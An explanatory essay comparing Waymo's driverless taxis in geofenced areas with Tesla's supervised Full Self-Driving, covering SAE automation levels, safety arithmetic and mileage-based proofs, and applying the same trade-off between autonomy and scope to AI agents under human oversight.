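# Full autonomy in a narrow domain versus partial autonomy in a broad one: two product strategies in driving and AI agents

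## The two strategies and the terms used to compare them

Companies that automate a large and varied activity can usually automate some of it long before they can automate all of it. In the meantime, they can sell a product that does the whole job without human help under limited conditions, or one that works under almost any conditions while a person supervises. The standard examples come from driving. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis inside mapped areas of American cities. Tesla, the electric-car maker, sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), software that steers, brakes and accelerates on nearly any road while the owner watches from the driver's seat. Companies that build AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer for a user, face a similar choice, and much of the vocabulary of automated driving also applies to them.

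### Two trips

A passenger in San Francisco can request a car through the Waymo app only inside the service area, as Waymo tells new riders. In July 2026 the Bay Area service area covered about 330 square miles, according to the fact-checking service Gigafact (2026). Its edge is a geofence, a mapped boundary outside which the service does not operate. The car arrives with no one in the front, and the driver's seat and steering wheel are off-limits to riders, according to Capital One's *A Guide to Using Waymo Taxis*. The software does all the driving from pickup to drop-off, and the passenger has no duty to watch the road. After a collision, Waymo sends its own roadside team, contacts the emergency services and takes questions about claims, according to its *Fully autonomous FAQs*.

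The owner of a Tesla Model Y in a town that Waymo does not serve can start a drive by touching "Start Self-Driving" on the screen and briefly pressing the brake to confirm. The car pulls out of its parking space, makes turns, changes lanes without waiting for her approval, stops at lights and parks at the destination. She is still the driver, however. Tesla writes in *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of the owner's manual, "You are driving Model Y at all times." A cabin camera monitors her attention, and if she keeps looking away, she gets escalating warnings. If she ignores them, the system shuts off for the rest of the drive, and after five such shut-offs she loses access to it for a week.

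When Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) cannot steer, it sounds a chime and gives a message to take over immediately, but the driver cannot count on a warning before every mistake. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* lists construction zones, debris, and turns across fast traffic among the situations where the driver may have to step in, and says the car "can suddenly swerve even when driving conditions appear normal".

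The Tesla owner therefore remains responsible for driving throughout the trip, however little she does with her hands. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a page on the website of the law professor Bryant Walker Smith, sorts trips by what they require of the person inside. The Tesla owner's trip is one where "you must drive for the entire trip", and the Waymo passenger's is one where you never need to drive and are not allowed to. These categories describe the person's role in driving, and a court may apportion blame for a crash differently.

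Tesla's product name has not made these terms easier to understand. In October 2026, after Germany called the name "Full Self-Driving" misleading, Tesla renamed the software Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe but kept the old name in the United States (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*).

### Levels and domains

Engineers describe the difference between the two trips with a scale from 0 to 5, defined in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard usually called J3016 in the industry. SAE, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers, divides driving into steering and speed control, watching the road and responding to it, and the fallback, which means dealing with the situation when the system fails or meets conditions it can't handle. The level depends on who does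 each part.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | Person who takes over on request | Limited |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
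| 5, full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The technology site TechSpot describes Full Self-Driving (Supervised) as a Level 2 system and Waymo's cars as Level 4. At Level 4 the car itself must be able to reach what SAE calls a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling over and stopping. Remote staff may still help. If an object in the lane stops a driverless car, a remote assistant can look through its cameras, see that the object is an empty bag, and clear the car to proceed. SAE counts this as advice because the software is still driving. A system that needed a remote person to perform the fallback would be Level 3.

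SAE warns against reading the level numbers as grades, as people often do. The levels don't rank systems by merit or sophistication, and no test can determine a system's level. The manufacturer assigns it according to the role it designed for the human. A supervised system that drove a million miles without an error would remain at Level 2 for as long as its maker expected a driver to supervise it.

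The last column of the table concerns the operational design domain, or simply the domain. This is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, including places, road types, weather, speeds and hours. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. A domain may be small because the technology can't handle more, but SAE notes that a company may also set its limits based on revenue or risk. A small service area is therefore weak evidence about what the software could do outside it.

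Domains also differ in how strictly they are enforced. SAE assumes that every Level 3 and Level 4 feature is designed to detect the limits of its domain and prevent operation beyond them, but it doesn't assume this for Levels 1 and 2. For example, the manual for Tesla's older Autosteer feature describes it as "intended for" multi-lane roads with clear lane markings, so keeping to that limit is partly up to the driver.

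Who does the driving is a separate question from where the system can drive. SAE calls the two "orthogonal" but acknowledges that it combines them in one scale for simplicity. An accurate description of a product therefore needs both a level and a domain. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, yet SAE considers a Level 3 car that drives on open roads in bad weather harder to build.

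### Breadth against autonomy

With breadth along one side and the need for a supervisor along the other, the products fall into four corners.

| | Narrow domain | Broad domain |
|---|---|---|
| **A person must supervise** | Traffic-jam assistance on freeways; Tesla's Autosteer | Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) |
| **No supervisor needed** | Waymo's taxis; airport shuttles | No product yet |

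Systems that are both narrow and supervised are probably the most familiar to ordinary drivers. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives the example of a system that keeps the car in its lane and maintains its following distance in a freeway traffic jam while the driver monitors the road.

Breadth is a matter of degree. Tesla advertises that its cars can drive "almost anywhere" under supervision, but owners cannot engage the system at 85 miles per hour or above, Tesla tells them not to use it with a trailer attached, and fog or direct sun can degrade it badly. Waymo's domain has grown to 13 metropolitan areas through its own app, and Austin and Atlanta through Uber, according to Waymo's fullest list. The corners also classify products rather than companies, since Tesla both sells driving software to owners and runs its own taxi service, Robotaxi.

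Both firms would like to end up in the bottom-right corner. SAE illustrates this with an owner who sends an empty car to the airport to collect the family, on any road a competent person could drive. Tesla began distributing version 15 of its software in November 2026, but the driver must still watch the road at all times, according to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026). Even a version that needed no supervisor would only be Level 4 if it worked only in some places or some weather.

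The two strategies have had names for more than a decade. *Automated and Autonomous Driving* (2015), a report from the International Transport Forum at the OECD, calls them "something everywhere" and "everything somewhere". In the "something everywhere" strategy, a company improves the automation in ordinary cars so that drivers hand over more and more of the task. In the "everything somewhere" strategy, it deploys vehicles without a human driver in a few settings and then adds settings. The report's principal authors, Bryant Walker Smith and Joakim Svensson, suggest that this could begin with a pilot in good weather at neighbourhood speeds on a corporate campus, expand to selected streets nearby and then to a handful of other towns, and later include higher speeds and more types of road.

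The forum expected "something everywhere" to suit the familiar model of selling or leasing cars to individuals, possibly with software subscriptions, and "everything somewhere" to lead to centrally owned, maintained and dispatched fleets. That prediction fits Tesla and Waymo well. The forum also associated "something everywhere" with traditional carmakers and "everything somewhere" with newcomers, which fits less well because Tesla was not a traditional carmaker. In 2015 the forum used "everywhere" loosely, since it thought freeways were the most promising early use for such cars, whereas Tesla has since taken the word almost literally.

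Smith and Svensson called their labels simplistic, but they remained in use. In *"Everything Somewhere" or "Something Everywhere"*, a study of how each strategy would work at a common type of road junction, Tafidis, Farah and colleagues (2021) call the choice between the two strategies the "classic dilemma" of automated vehicles.

### The same choice in software

An online retailer might install an agent that handles refunds. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, checks it against the returns policy, refunds the money and closes the case, without an employee approving any of these steps. It can read the order database and issue payments up to a fixed sum. Staff handle larger or unusual claims. This is a *scoped agent*, which completes one defined kind of task with a fixed set of tools and permissions. The list of permissions defines the agent's domain.

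A *general assistant* takes on many kinds of task, such as chasing a late delivery or reorganising a folder of contracts. Before it sends an email or deletes a file, it shows an approval prompt, which asks the user to allow the action, and waits for a response. The user's role is roughly that of the Tesla owner. Some researchers have also proposed numbered levels of autonomy for agents, modelled on the driving scale.

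Driving and AI agents differ in ways that affect safety. A driver has to watch continuously and may have only a second or two to react. An approval prompt holds the action until the user responds, which should make supervision easier. But the driver sees the road directly, while the user may see only a line of text describing the action and can approve a harmful command without understanding it. It is also far easier to change the autonomy or domain of a software product. If the user turns the prompts off, a general assistant becomes unsupervised in a broad domain, which no carmaker has achieved, whether or not the assistant is good enough to work that way. A *sandbox*, a separated computing environment that limits what an agent can reach or damage, can narrow the domain again.

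### Four stages of correcting a failure

Every product in the table makes mistakes, so a comparison has to cover how they are corrected. Correction has four stages: catching the error as it happens, noticing that separate errors form a pattern, containing the failure across all copies of the product, and fixing its cause.

In a hypothetical case, a city installs tram signals, which are white bars, beside the ordinary traffic lights at one junction. A car's software sometimes mistakes a vertical white bar for a green light and starts driving while the traffic light is red.

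*Catching* is done by whoever can stop the car. In a supervised car, the driver sees the red light and brakes. If drivers intervene in nine of every ten cases where the car starts to run a red light, the catch rate is 90%. A driverless car has no supervisor on board, so it gets through the junction safely only if another safeguard works or the cross traffic gives way.

Someone can *notice the pattern* only if reports of the separate errors reach one place and look alike. Supervision can make this harder. Tesla tells owners that takeovers are "expected from the driver", so a driver who brakes at the tram signal has no particular reason to report it, and the company must pick out that junction from many ordinary takeovers. A driverless operator has no takeovers to sort through. If one of its cars runs a red light, the incident is plainly linked to the company, although a wrong start that harms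 nobody could still go unnoticed.

*Containment* means stopping a known failure from recurring anywhere before anyone has repaired its cause. The taxi operator can remove the junction from the approved domain, a step called domain restriction, and route every car around it. The maker of the supervised system can send an update that disables the feature there, or warn its customers. Tesla asks owners to download updates as soon as they are available, which implies that some do not, and each car on the old version still has the fault. In the United States, the fix may also be a recall, a formal safety-defect filing with the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, even when the remedy is only new software.

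The *cure* comes when engineers have taught the system to read tram signals, tested it, and reopened the junction. Containment can be mistaken for a cure because the errors stop in both cases. A taxi service that avoids the junction for two years will have no errors there, even though its system still can't read tram signals.

A little arithmetic shows how the stages trade off. If a fleet makes *r* dangerous errors a day, supervisors catch a share *c* of them, and containment takes *T* days from the first error, then the number that get through is

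*r* × (1 − *c*) × *T*.

Suppose the software makes ten wrong starts a day in either fleet. A supervised fleet with a 90% catch rate and thirty days to containment lets 30 through, as does a driverless fleet with three days to containment. At a catch rate of 99%, the supervised fleet lets through only three, and the driverless operator would have to contain the failure in about seven hours to match it. The comparison therefore depends on how reliably people catch errors and how fast companies contain them, both of which researchers can measure. The formula leaves out how bad each error is, and it treats *r* as equal in the two fleets, which it seldom will be.

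For the refund agent, *r* would count wrongful payments, and containment could be as quick as withdrawing the agent's permission to pay. The retailer can also try to get the money back, but there is no equivalent remedy at the junction.

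## The theoretical case for starting narrow and for starting broad

The formula for uncaught errors took the error rate, *r*, as given. Each strategy also rests on an argument about how a company can lower *r* until the software no longer needs a human, and about who prevents accidents in the meantime. The people who first made these arguments in public were mostly defending their own companies' choices, and some of their premises have held up better than others.

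### The argument for a narrow start

Software that drives only in a limited domain has to handle fewer kinds of situation. *Where driverless cars still have some catching up to do*, an article from Fraunhofer's institute for cognitive systems, gives the example of a 50 mph sign that stands between a freeway and its exit lane. A human driver can tell from the context that the limit applies only to the exit. Software that drives on every freeway must make the same inference at exits its engineers have never seen. Inside a geofence, the engineers can record on the map which lane each sign governs. The operator can agree with the city how to handle new roadworks, and remote assistants can deal with unfamiliar objects in the road. These measures replace a general problem with a list of local ones that staff can work through.

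The second part of the argument is that nobody inside the car has to pay attention. Chris Urmson, who then ran the Google project that became Waymo, made this case in his 2015 TED talk, *How a driverless car sees the road*. The project's monthly notes, *Scenes from the street, June 2015*, referred readers to the talk for an explanation of why Google was building a fully self-driving car.

Urmson's main evidence was a trial from 2013, in which Google lent cars to 100 employees who did not work on the project. The cars were experimental and could fail, so the employees got two hours of training and had to watch the road. They all told Google that they loved the car. Then Urmson's team looked at what they had been doing in it. One man noticed that his phone was running low, turned round to get a laptop out of his backpack and again to get the cable, and plugged the phone into the laptop while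 the car was doing 65 miles per hour on a freeway. Urmson concluded that "the better the technology gets, the less reliable the driver is going to get."

He didn't say how many of the 100 behaved like this, so the trial is closer to an anecdote than a measurement. But these were trained employees who knew the car could fail, and ordinary customers probably wouldn't do better.

### Worked example 1: a better system with a less attentive driver

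The numbers in this example and the two later ones are illustrative. Suppose a supervised system makes one dangerous error every 1,000 miles and the driver catches 99% of these errors, which leaves one uncaught error every 100,000 miles. The company then improves the software so that it makes one dangerous error every 10,000 miles. If the driver now catches only 90% of the errors, there is still one uncaught error every 100,000 miles.

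With *e* errors per mile and a catch rate of *c*, the earlier formula gives *e* × (1 − *c*) uncaught errors per mile. A tenfold rise in the share of errors the driver misses therefore cancels a tenfold improvement in the software. If her catch rate fell to 80%, there would be an uncaught error every 50,000 miles with the better software, and she would be less safe than before the update. If it stayed at 99%, she would be ten times safer.

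The disagreement about supervision therefore depends on how fast *c* falls as *e* falls. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would see an error about once a month with the first system and about once every ten months with the second, and her attention would plausibly slip. Psychologists have studied how far attention slips in drivers and other operators.

The example doesn't justify removing the driver, though. Without her, the better system would make an uncaught dangerous error every 10,000 miles, ten times as often as with an inattentive supervisor. Urmson's point about attention supports a driverless service only if the company can also make the software far more reliable on its own, which is why the narrow strategy needs the limited domain.

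### The argument for a broad start

In *Master Plan, Part Deux*, an open letter on Tesla's website, Elon Musk (2016) explained why Tesla was releasing partial autonomy before its cars could drive themselves. The most important reason, he wrote, was that Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was already significantly safer than a person driving alone "when used correctly", so it would be "morally reprehensible" to withhold it for fear of bad press or legal liability. His argument depends heavily on people using Autopilot correctly, and Urmson's trial gives a reason to doubt that they will.

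A broad product also brings in money earlier. Customers buy the car with its cameras and computer, and they supervise it without pay wherever they live. Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes cameras, chips and software for driver assistance, has made this business case. Its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, explained in *Navigating the Winding Road Toward Driverless Mobility* (2019) that driver assistance, by then in more than 34 million vehicles, was funding the development of autonomous ones. It also tested the components, because carmakers ran their own safety checks on Mobileye's technology in dozens of new models a year. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, the company's technology chief, compared the work to a marathon in a 2023 talk that Mobileye published. He advised making incremental improvements while keeping a solid business throughout, and not attempting something "you cannot hold your breath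 for long enough" to finish.

The third argument for starting broad is data. In CleanTechnica's *Tesla Has The Right Approach To Self-Driving Cars*, written soon after Tesla released Autopilot, Michael Barnard described the owners as teachers. He said Tesla collected every action by the software and every intervention by a driver, so that every car benefited from what earlier cars had done on the same stretch of road. He reported that within days Teslas were slowing for corners they had previously taken at full speed. Google's cars could not leave the routes that Google had mapped to the centimetre, while a group of Tesla owners had already crossed the United States in under 59 hours with Autopilot doing about 96% of the driving. Barnard was right that a supervised car could go almost anywhere immediately, but he was an enthusiastic outsider who took the absence of crashes in the first few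 days as evidence of safety.

In May 2016 Sterling Anderson, who led Tesla's Autopilot work, made the same case to Fortune (2016), saying there was "no substitute for empirical real world data". He put the distance driven since October 2014 at about 780 million miles, but that figure included all miles driven by cars with the Autopilot hardware, whether or not the software was driving.

Tesla's advantage in miles driven has since become very large. In his 2016 letter, Musk wrote that the fleet was learning from just over 3 million miles a day. By late April 2026, owners were driving about 29 million miles a day with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), according to Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026). Waymo's published safety figures were based on 127 million driverless miles, according to the same article, a distance Tesla's customers would cover in less than five days. A situation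 that arises once in 10 million miles would have come up about 13 times in Waymo's total, but would come up about three times a day for Tesla's fleet.

Even if Tesla's cars meet a rare event three times a day, the company can learn from it only if it can find those examples among 29 million miles of driving. In a summary of its leaders' 2024 talks, Mobileye argued that rare but critical scenarios remain underrepresented even in huge data sets, and that a system trained to imitate drivers will also pick up their bad habits, such as rolling through stop signs. Mobileye sells a rival approach, so readers should discount its criticism of Tesla somewhat, but the problem of rare events is real.

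The data argument also has a moral version, which is that accepting small risks early could bring larger gains later if early use speeds up learning. Kalra and Groves (2017) raise this possibility in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, which models the safety effects of highly automated vehicles over time instead of only at their introduction. The argument supports the broad strategy only if customers' supervised miles speed up learning.

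### The dispute over the gradual route

Urmson denied that steady improvement would turn driver assistance into self-driving. He said this was like claiming that "if I work really hard at jumping, one day I'll be able to fly". He cited driver inattention and two technical reasons.

One of his reasons was a calculation. Human drivers make a mistake that leads to an accident about once every 100,000 miles, so an emergency-braking system has to act correctly about that often. A self-driving system makes perhaps ten decisions a second, or about 1,000 per mile, so the gap is 100,000 times 1,000, or 10⁸. His other reason was that the two systems can handle uncertainty differently. An assistance system can't brake for every pedestrian at the kerb who might step out, because drivers would not accept constant false alarms, whereas a self-driving car can slow down, take a better look and then respond.

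Both reasons apply better to the emergency brakes of 2015 than to Tesla's current product. Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers and brakes continuously, so it makes decisions about as often as a driverless system does, and nothing prevents it from slowing down for a hesitant pedestrian. On those measures, driver assistance has improved much more than Urmson expected. The remaining gap is reliability without human supervision, and drivers using version 15 of Tesla's system still have to watch the road.

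Shashua's position was between Google's and Tesla's, and it changed over the years. In Automotive Engineering's *Mobileye on the Road* (2017), he divided the industry using nearly the same labels as the International Transport Forum. He put Google at the head of the "somewhere" camp and Mobileye and most carmakers in the "everywhere" camp. He admitted that the "everywhere" approach was risky because it needed near-human perception and nobody knew how long that would take or whether it would succeed.

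By 2019 he was arguing that robotaxis had to come before driverless private cars, for reasons of cost, regulation and geography. The sensors and computers for a driverless car cost tens of thousands of dollars, which a taxi could earn back, but he thought a private buyer would pay no more than a few thousand. A regulator could license one fleet operator for one use in one region and demand extensive reports, whereas licensing private cars would mean rewriting the law on vehicles and drivers. And a private driverless car would have to work everywhere to be worth buying, while a taxi could stay inside its geofence. Meanwhile, Mobileye would keep selling driver assistance.

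He was blunter about Tesla. In January 2021 he called its method of developing a self-driving beta "brute force" and predicted that it would hit a "glass ceiling" (Nedelea, 2021, *Mobileye CEO Says Tesla's Autopilot Development Will Hit 'A Glass Ceiling'*). At a trade show in 2025 he said Waymo had reached very high reliability in a small domain at high cost, while Tesla had begun with wide coverage, low cost and a failure every 5 to 10 hours (Driving Vision News, 2025, *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"*). At an average of 30 miles per hour, that is one failure every 150 to 300 miles. The figure came from a competitor and refers to Tesla's early approach, so it is weak evidence about Tesla's software in 2026.

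Mobileye's plan combines features of both strategies. Shashua told Carrier Management (2024) that drivers could first be allowed to stop paying attention on highways, and later on secondary roads. He noted that about 90% of a drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles is on interstates. Mobileye's system for highways, which Audi plans to launch first in 2027, would work at up to 130 km/h, and the driver would still have to supervise the car on other roads. Driving Vision News put the system's cost at $4,500 to $6,000, compared with $2,000 to $2,500 for the supervised version. The supervised product gives Mobileye income and data, while the company removes supervision one domain at a time, much as Waymo does with cities.

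### How many miles a proof takes

A company that wants to remove the driver has to show that the software is safe enough without one. In *Driving to safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated how much test driving that would take. Their simplest case assumes that the cars have no fatal crashes during the test.

Let *F* be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is then (1 − *F*)ⁿ. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so take *F* = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. To claim with 95% confidence that the cars are no worse than this, the test must be long enough that cars exactly this deadly would have only a 5% chance of passing it:

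(1 − *F*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *F*) ≈ 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

Dividing three by the failure rate to be ruled out gives roughly the number of failure-free miles a test needs. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to finish such a test. By similar reasoning, a single death would lengthen the test to about 435 million miles.

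Stronger claims need far more driving, and claims about more common events need less.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than this rate, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance that the test detects it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

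Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety" before release and need other methods as well, such as simulation and tests of particular scenarios. (Kalra disclosed that her spouse was a principal engineer on Google's driverless car project, and said that neither her spouse nor Google had any influence on the work.)

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a paper published by SAE, compared RAND's estimate of 5 billion miles for a 20% improvement with Volvo's estimate of 5 billion for a 50% improvement and Mobileye's of 30 billion for 99.9%. It criticized all three for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. That objection applies to the figures in billions but not to the 275 million, which comes from an exact formula for zero failures.

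In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher raised a more basic objection. Kalra and Paddock consider only a car's mileage, the researcher argued, but no company would put a car on the road without strong evidence from elsewhere. The researcher would ask how much the miles add to that earlier evidence. The researcher also defended mileage calculations as a check on optimism, because they assume that nothing changes during the test. If a company's miles are too few even under that assumption, its claim is certainly too strong.

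In practice, Kalra and Paddock note, developers keep altering the software, so the cars that finish a test differ from those that began it. Human driving also gets safer, with deaths per 100 million miles falling from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Mobileye adds that a long time between failures is necessary but not sufficient. Its published safety methodology also requires a company to eliminate "unreasonable risk" and to state openly where it draws the line.

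### Why the proof stops at the edge of the domain

The formula assumes that the chance of a death is the same on every mile. If a fleet drives 275 million miles on dry city streets without a death, the result doesn't carry over to freeways or snow, where the chance of a death per mile may be quite different. The human benchmark has to match as well. The figure of 1.09 is an average over all American roads, but a taxi that drives only on slow streets should have to beat the death rate of human drivers on slow streets.

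In a broad domain, the average can hide the worst parts. Suppose that 1% of those 275 million miles were in snow. That leaves 2.75 million snowy miles without a death, and the shortcut gives 3 / 2.75 million, or about 109 deaths per 100 million miles. Even with no deaths in all 275 million miles, the death rate in snow could therefore be a hundred times the benchmark.

A small domain does not reduce the 275 million miles needed. Its miles resemble one another, so the result applies more closely to the driving the company is about to do, but they take longer to collect.

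Tesla's customers could drive 275 million miles in about ten days, but they would be ready to intervene, so the crash rate would measure the combined performance of the driver and the software. In the first worked example, the two systems would have identical crash records even though one makes ten times as many errors.

Developers can try to separate the two by examining each intervention afterwards and estimating what the car would have done alone. Google did this in its own tests with trained drivers, and Fortune (2016) reported that human drivers had prevented Google's cars from causing an accident 13 times. These estimates are judgements about events that never happened, and they are harder to make with untrained customers. A cautious owner may brake before an error that the software was never going to make. Supervised miles are also a biased sample, since owners can switch the system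 off in heavy rain or at a junction they distrust. They are therefore useful for finding where a system fails but a poor guide to how it would perform alone.

In 2016 Musk compared the national rate of one death every 89 million miles with Autopilot's total mileage, which would soon pass twice that distance. Even with no deaths, 178 million miles would fall short of the 267 million that the formula requires for that rate, and Autopilot was designed mainly for freeways, which have fewer deaths per mile than other roads. In the same letter he estimated that worldwide approval of true self-driving would take about 6 billion miles. Tesla passed that mark with drivers supervising, and in January 2026 Musk said safe unsupervised driving would need about 10 billion. Electrek reported that the fleet reached 10 billion in the spring, and owners still had to supervise. Those miles may well have been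 valuable for training, but they could not show that the driver was unnecessary.

### Worked example 2: a new road type

Suppose a driverless fleet has one serious failure per million miles. The company then opens a new type of road on which the cars fail once every 50,000 miles, and 10% of the fleet's miles move there. The overall failure rate per mile becomes

0.9 × (1 / 1,000,000) + 0.1 × (1 / 50,000) = 0.0000029,

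or about one failure every 345,000 miles. The fleet is now almost three times as dangerous, and the new roads account for about 69% of the failures with a tenth of the driving. If the company withdraws that road type and the miles go back to the old roads, the rate returns to one per million. Waymo has taken this kind of step with freeways.

Domain restriction works this well only when the failures cluster around something the company can identify and the car can detect. If the same failures were scattered over all roads, for example at moments when low sun shines behind a cyclist, restricting where the car drives would not remove them.

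Detecting the edge of the domain can be difficult. A car can easily check its position against a geofence, but rain that turns heavy during a trip has no fixed boundary. Suppose a car fails once per million miles inside its domain and once per 1,000 miles outside it. If one mile in every thousand falls outside without the system recognising it, the overall failure rate doubles. A supervised car relies partly on the driver, who can also see the weather, to notice such changes.

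The remaining objection to the narrow strategy is that each new area costs money. In 2017 Shashua described how the "somewhere" camp sends out a vehicle to record a dense laser scan of every street, which produces gigabytes of data per kilometre. The map then has to be updated in near real time, and he said he didn't know how they would do that. Mobileye's alternative was to have customers' cars report only landmarks such as signs, kerbs and lane markings. After nine passes by ordinary cars, its system could map a road in about 10 kilobytes per kilometre, at what he called almost zero cost. Waymo's expansion to more than a dozen metropolitan areas suggests that a company with a rich parent can afford the expense. But it has to pay again for each new city, whereas a broad product reaches a new town when someone there buys a car.

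### Worked example 3: an agent with fifty steps

An AI agent's task is a series of actions, and an early mistake can ruin everything after it. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes a 50-step task correctly about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰) and a five-step task about 95% of the time. To reach 95% on the 50-step task, it would need to get about 99.9% of the steps right.

A narrow start for agents can therefore mean short tasks as well as few kinds of task. Human supervision can also raise reliability. If a person checks every step and fixes nine errors out of ten, reliability rises from 99% to 99.9% per step, and a 50-step task succeeds about 95% of the time. But checking 50 steps carefully may take the person longer than doing the task.

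The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. Real agents often can recover, for example by trying another command when one fails with an error message, so 60% is too pessimistic for tasks where mistakes are visible. It is more realistic when mistakes go unnoticed, such as when the agent refunds the wrong amount.

The steps are also rarely equally reliable. If 49 steps each succeed 99.9% of the time and one succeeds only 70% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 67% of the time, and perfecting the other 49 would raise that only to 70%. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) makes the general point that the weakest step limits a workflow, however reliable the steps are on average.

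### Trading autonomy against power to act

Damir Safin and Dian Balta of fortiss, a Bavarian software research institute, wrote for public bodies and other regulated organisations. They describe an agent on two five-level scales, autonomy and agency. Autonomy is how much the agent does without human involvement, from carrying out single commands to running alone while a person monitors. Agency is what the agent can perceive and change. At the lowest level it can only reason about text the user supplies, in the middle it can read outside sources, and at the highest it can take actions that are hard to undo, such as making payments or submitting final documents.

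Safin and Balta argue that many combinations of autonomy and power won't work in practice, although a designer can set the two separately and other researchers had treated them as independent. The more an agent does alone, the fewer chances a person has to correct it, so the designer has to limit its powers to what the model can handle reliably. An organisation that wants the agent to have more power must bring people back in. The EU's AI Act has a similar effect, because it requires human oversight of high-risk uses.

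| | Little power to act | Much power to act |
|---|---|---|
| **Person directs each step** | Summarises a document that the user supplies | Updates an official record on command |
| **Agent runs alone** | Scans new laws and posts briefings for staff | Carries out a whole procurement and files the contracts |

Safin and Balta consider the first of these hardly worth having and the last out of reach for now. The other two are workable, and they correspond roughly to supervised and driverless products. Unlike a car, however, an agent can work across a broad domain while having little ability to do damage. The agent that reads new laws may cover every subject on which a parliament legislates, but it can't alter anything except an internal dashboard. A car has no equivalent of read-only access, because anything that drives can hit someone.

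The paper also describes ways to move along the two scales. A designer can put a limit inside a tool, so that the tool rejects forbidden requests whatever the model tries. An agent can write to a draft that becomes official only when someone commits it. Fixed checkpoints make the agent wait for a person at a chosen step, while escalation lets it run until it judges a case ambiguous or outside its permitted scope.

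In one of their two worked cases, a public office has to send each incoming document to the right department. The agent classifies and summarises each document and emails it on, and its tools block it from changing anything outside that job. The designers considered having an expert approve every email. As the classifier improved, they dropped that checkpoint and kept only the escalation of items with low confidence scores to an expert. A misdirected email still reaches a person who can notice the mistake. This gradual move from supervised to unsupervised work was feasible because the task was narrow and a wrong email is easy to correct.

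Escalation has the same weakness as a car's detection of its domain. It protects only against errors the agent suspects, so the agent won't escalate a wrong classification it is confident in. Safin and Balta report no error rates for either case, and they describe their curves of equally workable designs as qualitative, without a formula. They also expect better models to make more powerful and more autonomous agents workable, so today's limits would change. Their framework helps a designer see which permission to remove or which step to check, but it doesn't specify how much autonomy to give up for a given permission.

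## What the companies did, from 2009 to December 2026

Waymo has spent about seventeen years on a strategy that started with a narrow domain, and Tesla about eleven on one that started with a broad domain. By December 2026 both companies ran driverless taxis inside geofences, and Tesla was still selling its supervised software. These histories can be compared with what each strategy's defenders predicted, although they are far from a controlled experiment.

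### How Waymo widened its domain

Waymo began in 2009 as a secret project inside Google, according to WLRN's *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets*. Its first 10 million miles took ten years, according to Kothari in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. After the 2013 trial in which Google employees stopped watching the road, the project aimed for cars that would need no supervisor. It introduced them first in Phoenix, Arizona, and opened driverless rides there to the general public in October 2020.

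Most of the growth came after May 2024, when Waymo was selling about 50,000 rides a week in a few markets. During 2026 it reported more than 500,000 a week, and the number of markets rose to 15, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Waymo will probably miss its goal of passing one million paid rides a week by the end of 2026, since press reports in early December still cited the 500,000 figure. Its California rides reached a record of about 357,000 a week in September, only 8% above their April peak, according to Hubbard's (2026) *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, which uses the company's filings with the state's utilities commission.

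Waymo opens each new area in steps. When it entered Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando in February 2026, it first gave access to a limited number of people with its app. It did much the same in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, which brought the service to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). An approved area can be much larger than the area a company serves. After California approved an expansion in August, the territory in Waymo's filings grew from 1,796 census tracts in five counties to 6,298 in 18. Hubbard treats the larger territory as a statement of intent, because the public version of the filings hides how many trips took place in each tract.

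Waymo halted freeway driving in the spring of 2026, brought it back gradually from the end of July, and suspended it again in November in all five markets that had it, after California barred its cars from the state's freeways, according to СЕГА's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026). Waymo may have lost customers during the first pause. Its California rides fell from about 315,000 a week in June to an average of 288,000 a week in July and August, then jumped in September once freeway service had partly resumed. Hubbard notes that the timing fits, but a slow summer could explain some of the dip.

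Weather also still limits the service. Uber, whose app is the only way to book a Waymo in Austin and Atlanta, complained that the cars suddenly went out of service in bad weather, according to a Financial Times report cited in Infobae's *Waymo explica por qué dejará de usar autos de Uber en 2028* (2026). Neither company has published details. Stopping in a storm may be the safe choice, but it makes the service less useful to passengers than a human driver.

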